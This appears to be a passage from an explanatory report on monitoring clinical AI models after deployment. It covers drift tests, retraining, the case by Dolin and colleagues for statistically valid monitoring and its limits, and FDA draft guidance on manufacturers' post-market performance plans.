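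Updating the model required outcomes, even though raising the alarm did not. The best update method retrained the model on the previous 60 days of data, a period chosen partly to allow for delays in obtaining outcomes. A hospital with those outcomes can first test whether the risk has passed the tolerance, and leave the model alone if it has not. Unnecessary updates can harm the model's performance. In the Toronto study, longer training periods made the model overfit and forget what it had learned earlier, and fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals made it perform worse at academic ones.

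### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They call a method "statistically valid" if it has explicit guarantees on its error rates under assumptions stated in advance.

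One scheme begins with a test for any change in the data. If it finds one, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance or below a fixed minimum. The team then looks for the patient group with the largest decline, collects labels for that group and recalibrates the model.

Dolin and colleagues' strongest argument is about accountability. When clinicians notice a decline in a model's performance by chance, patients may already have been harmed, and an average can hide a decline in one group. A test specified in advance leaves a record that others can check. By contrast, they argue, models that update themselves continually give auditors no fixed version to examine and can lose accuracy without anyone noticing.

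But a valid first test can still raise needless alarms, because in any two-sample test an alarm about a benign shift counts as correct. Only the second test includes a tolerance. The order of the tests is also questionable. If the first test uses only inputs, it can miss a pure concept shift, and the second test would then never examine it. If the first test uses outcomes, the hospital could test performance directly.

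Regular checks also need a correction for repeated testing. Dolin and colleagues mention suitable methods, but their basic tests assume that patients within each period are independent, which would not hold during an outbreak on a ward. They acknowledge that labels are scarce, that tests lose power with many variables, and that a hospital must balance false alarms, delay, labelling costs and detail about subgroups. They do not cover how monitoring affects treatment or patient outcomes.

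### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In nonbinding draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to explain how they established the true condition of patients in their validation data, how uncertain those determinations are, and how results differ between subgroups. A hospital needs this information to compare its own labelled sample with the manufacturer's error rate.

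MedTech Dive reports that the draft also recommends a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it reaches the market. Manufacturers should track performance and any changes in inputs or context that could affect it. The FDA typically does not require such a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which covers devices similar to existing ones. It may require one for new types of devices authorized through the de novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval, the strictest route.

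In principle, the draft separates input drift from performance loss. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft accepts that factors which could change performance "may not always raise concerns about patient harm". Under the draft, manufacturers should consider how factors such as data drift affect safety and effectiveness.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same kind of change, which "may lead to performance degradation". It asks what triggers a closer evaluation and how organizations define and respond to degradation, but it sets no tolerance and states that it is not guidance. An FDA discussion paper (August 2026) asked for views on the monitoring of devices that use generative AI.

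The January 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework, but gave no timetable.
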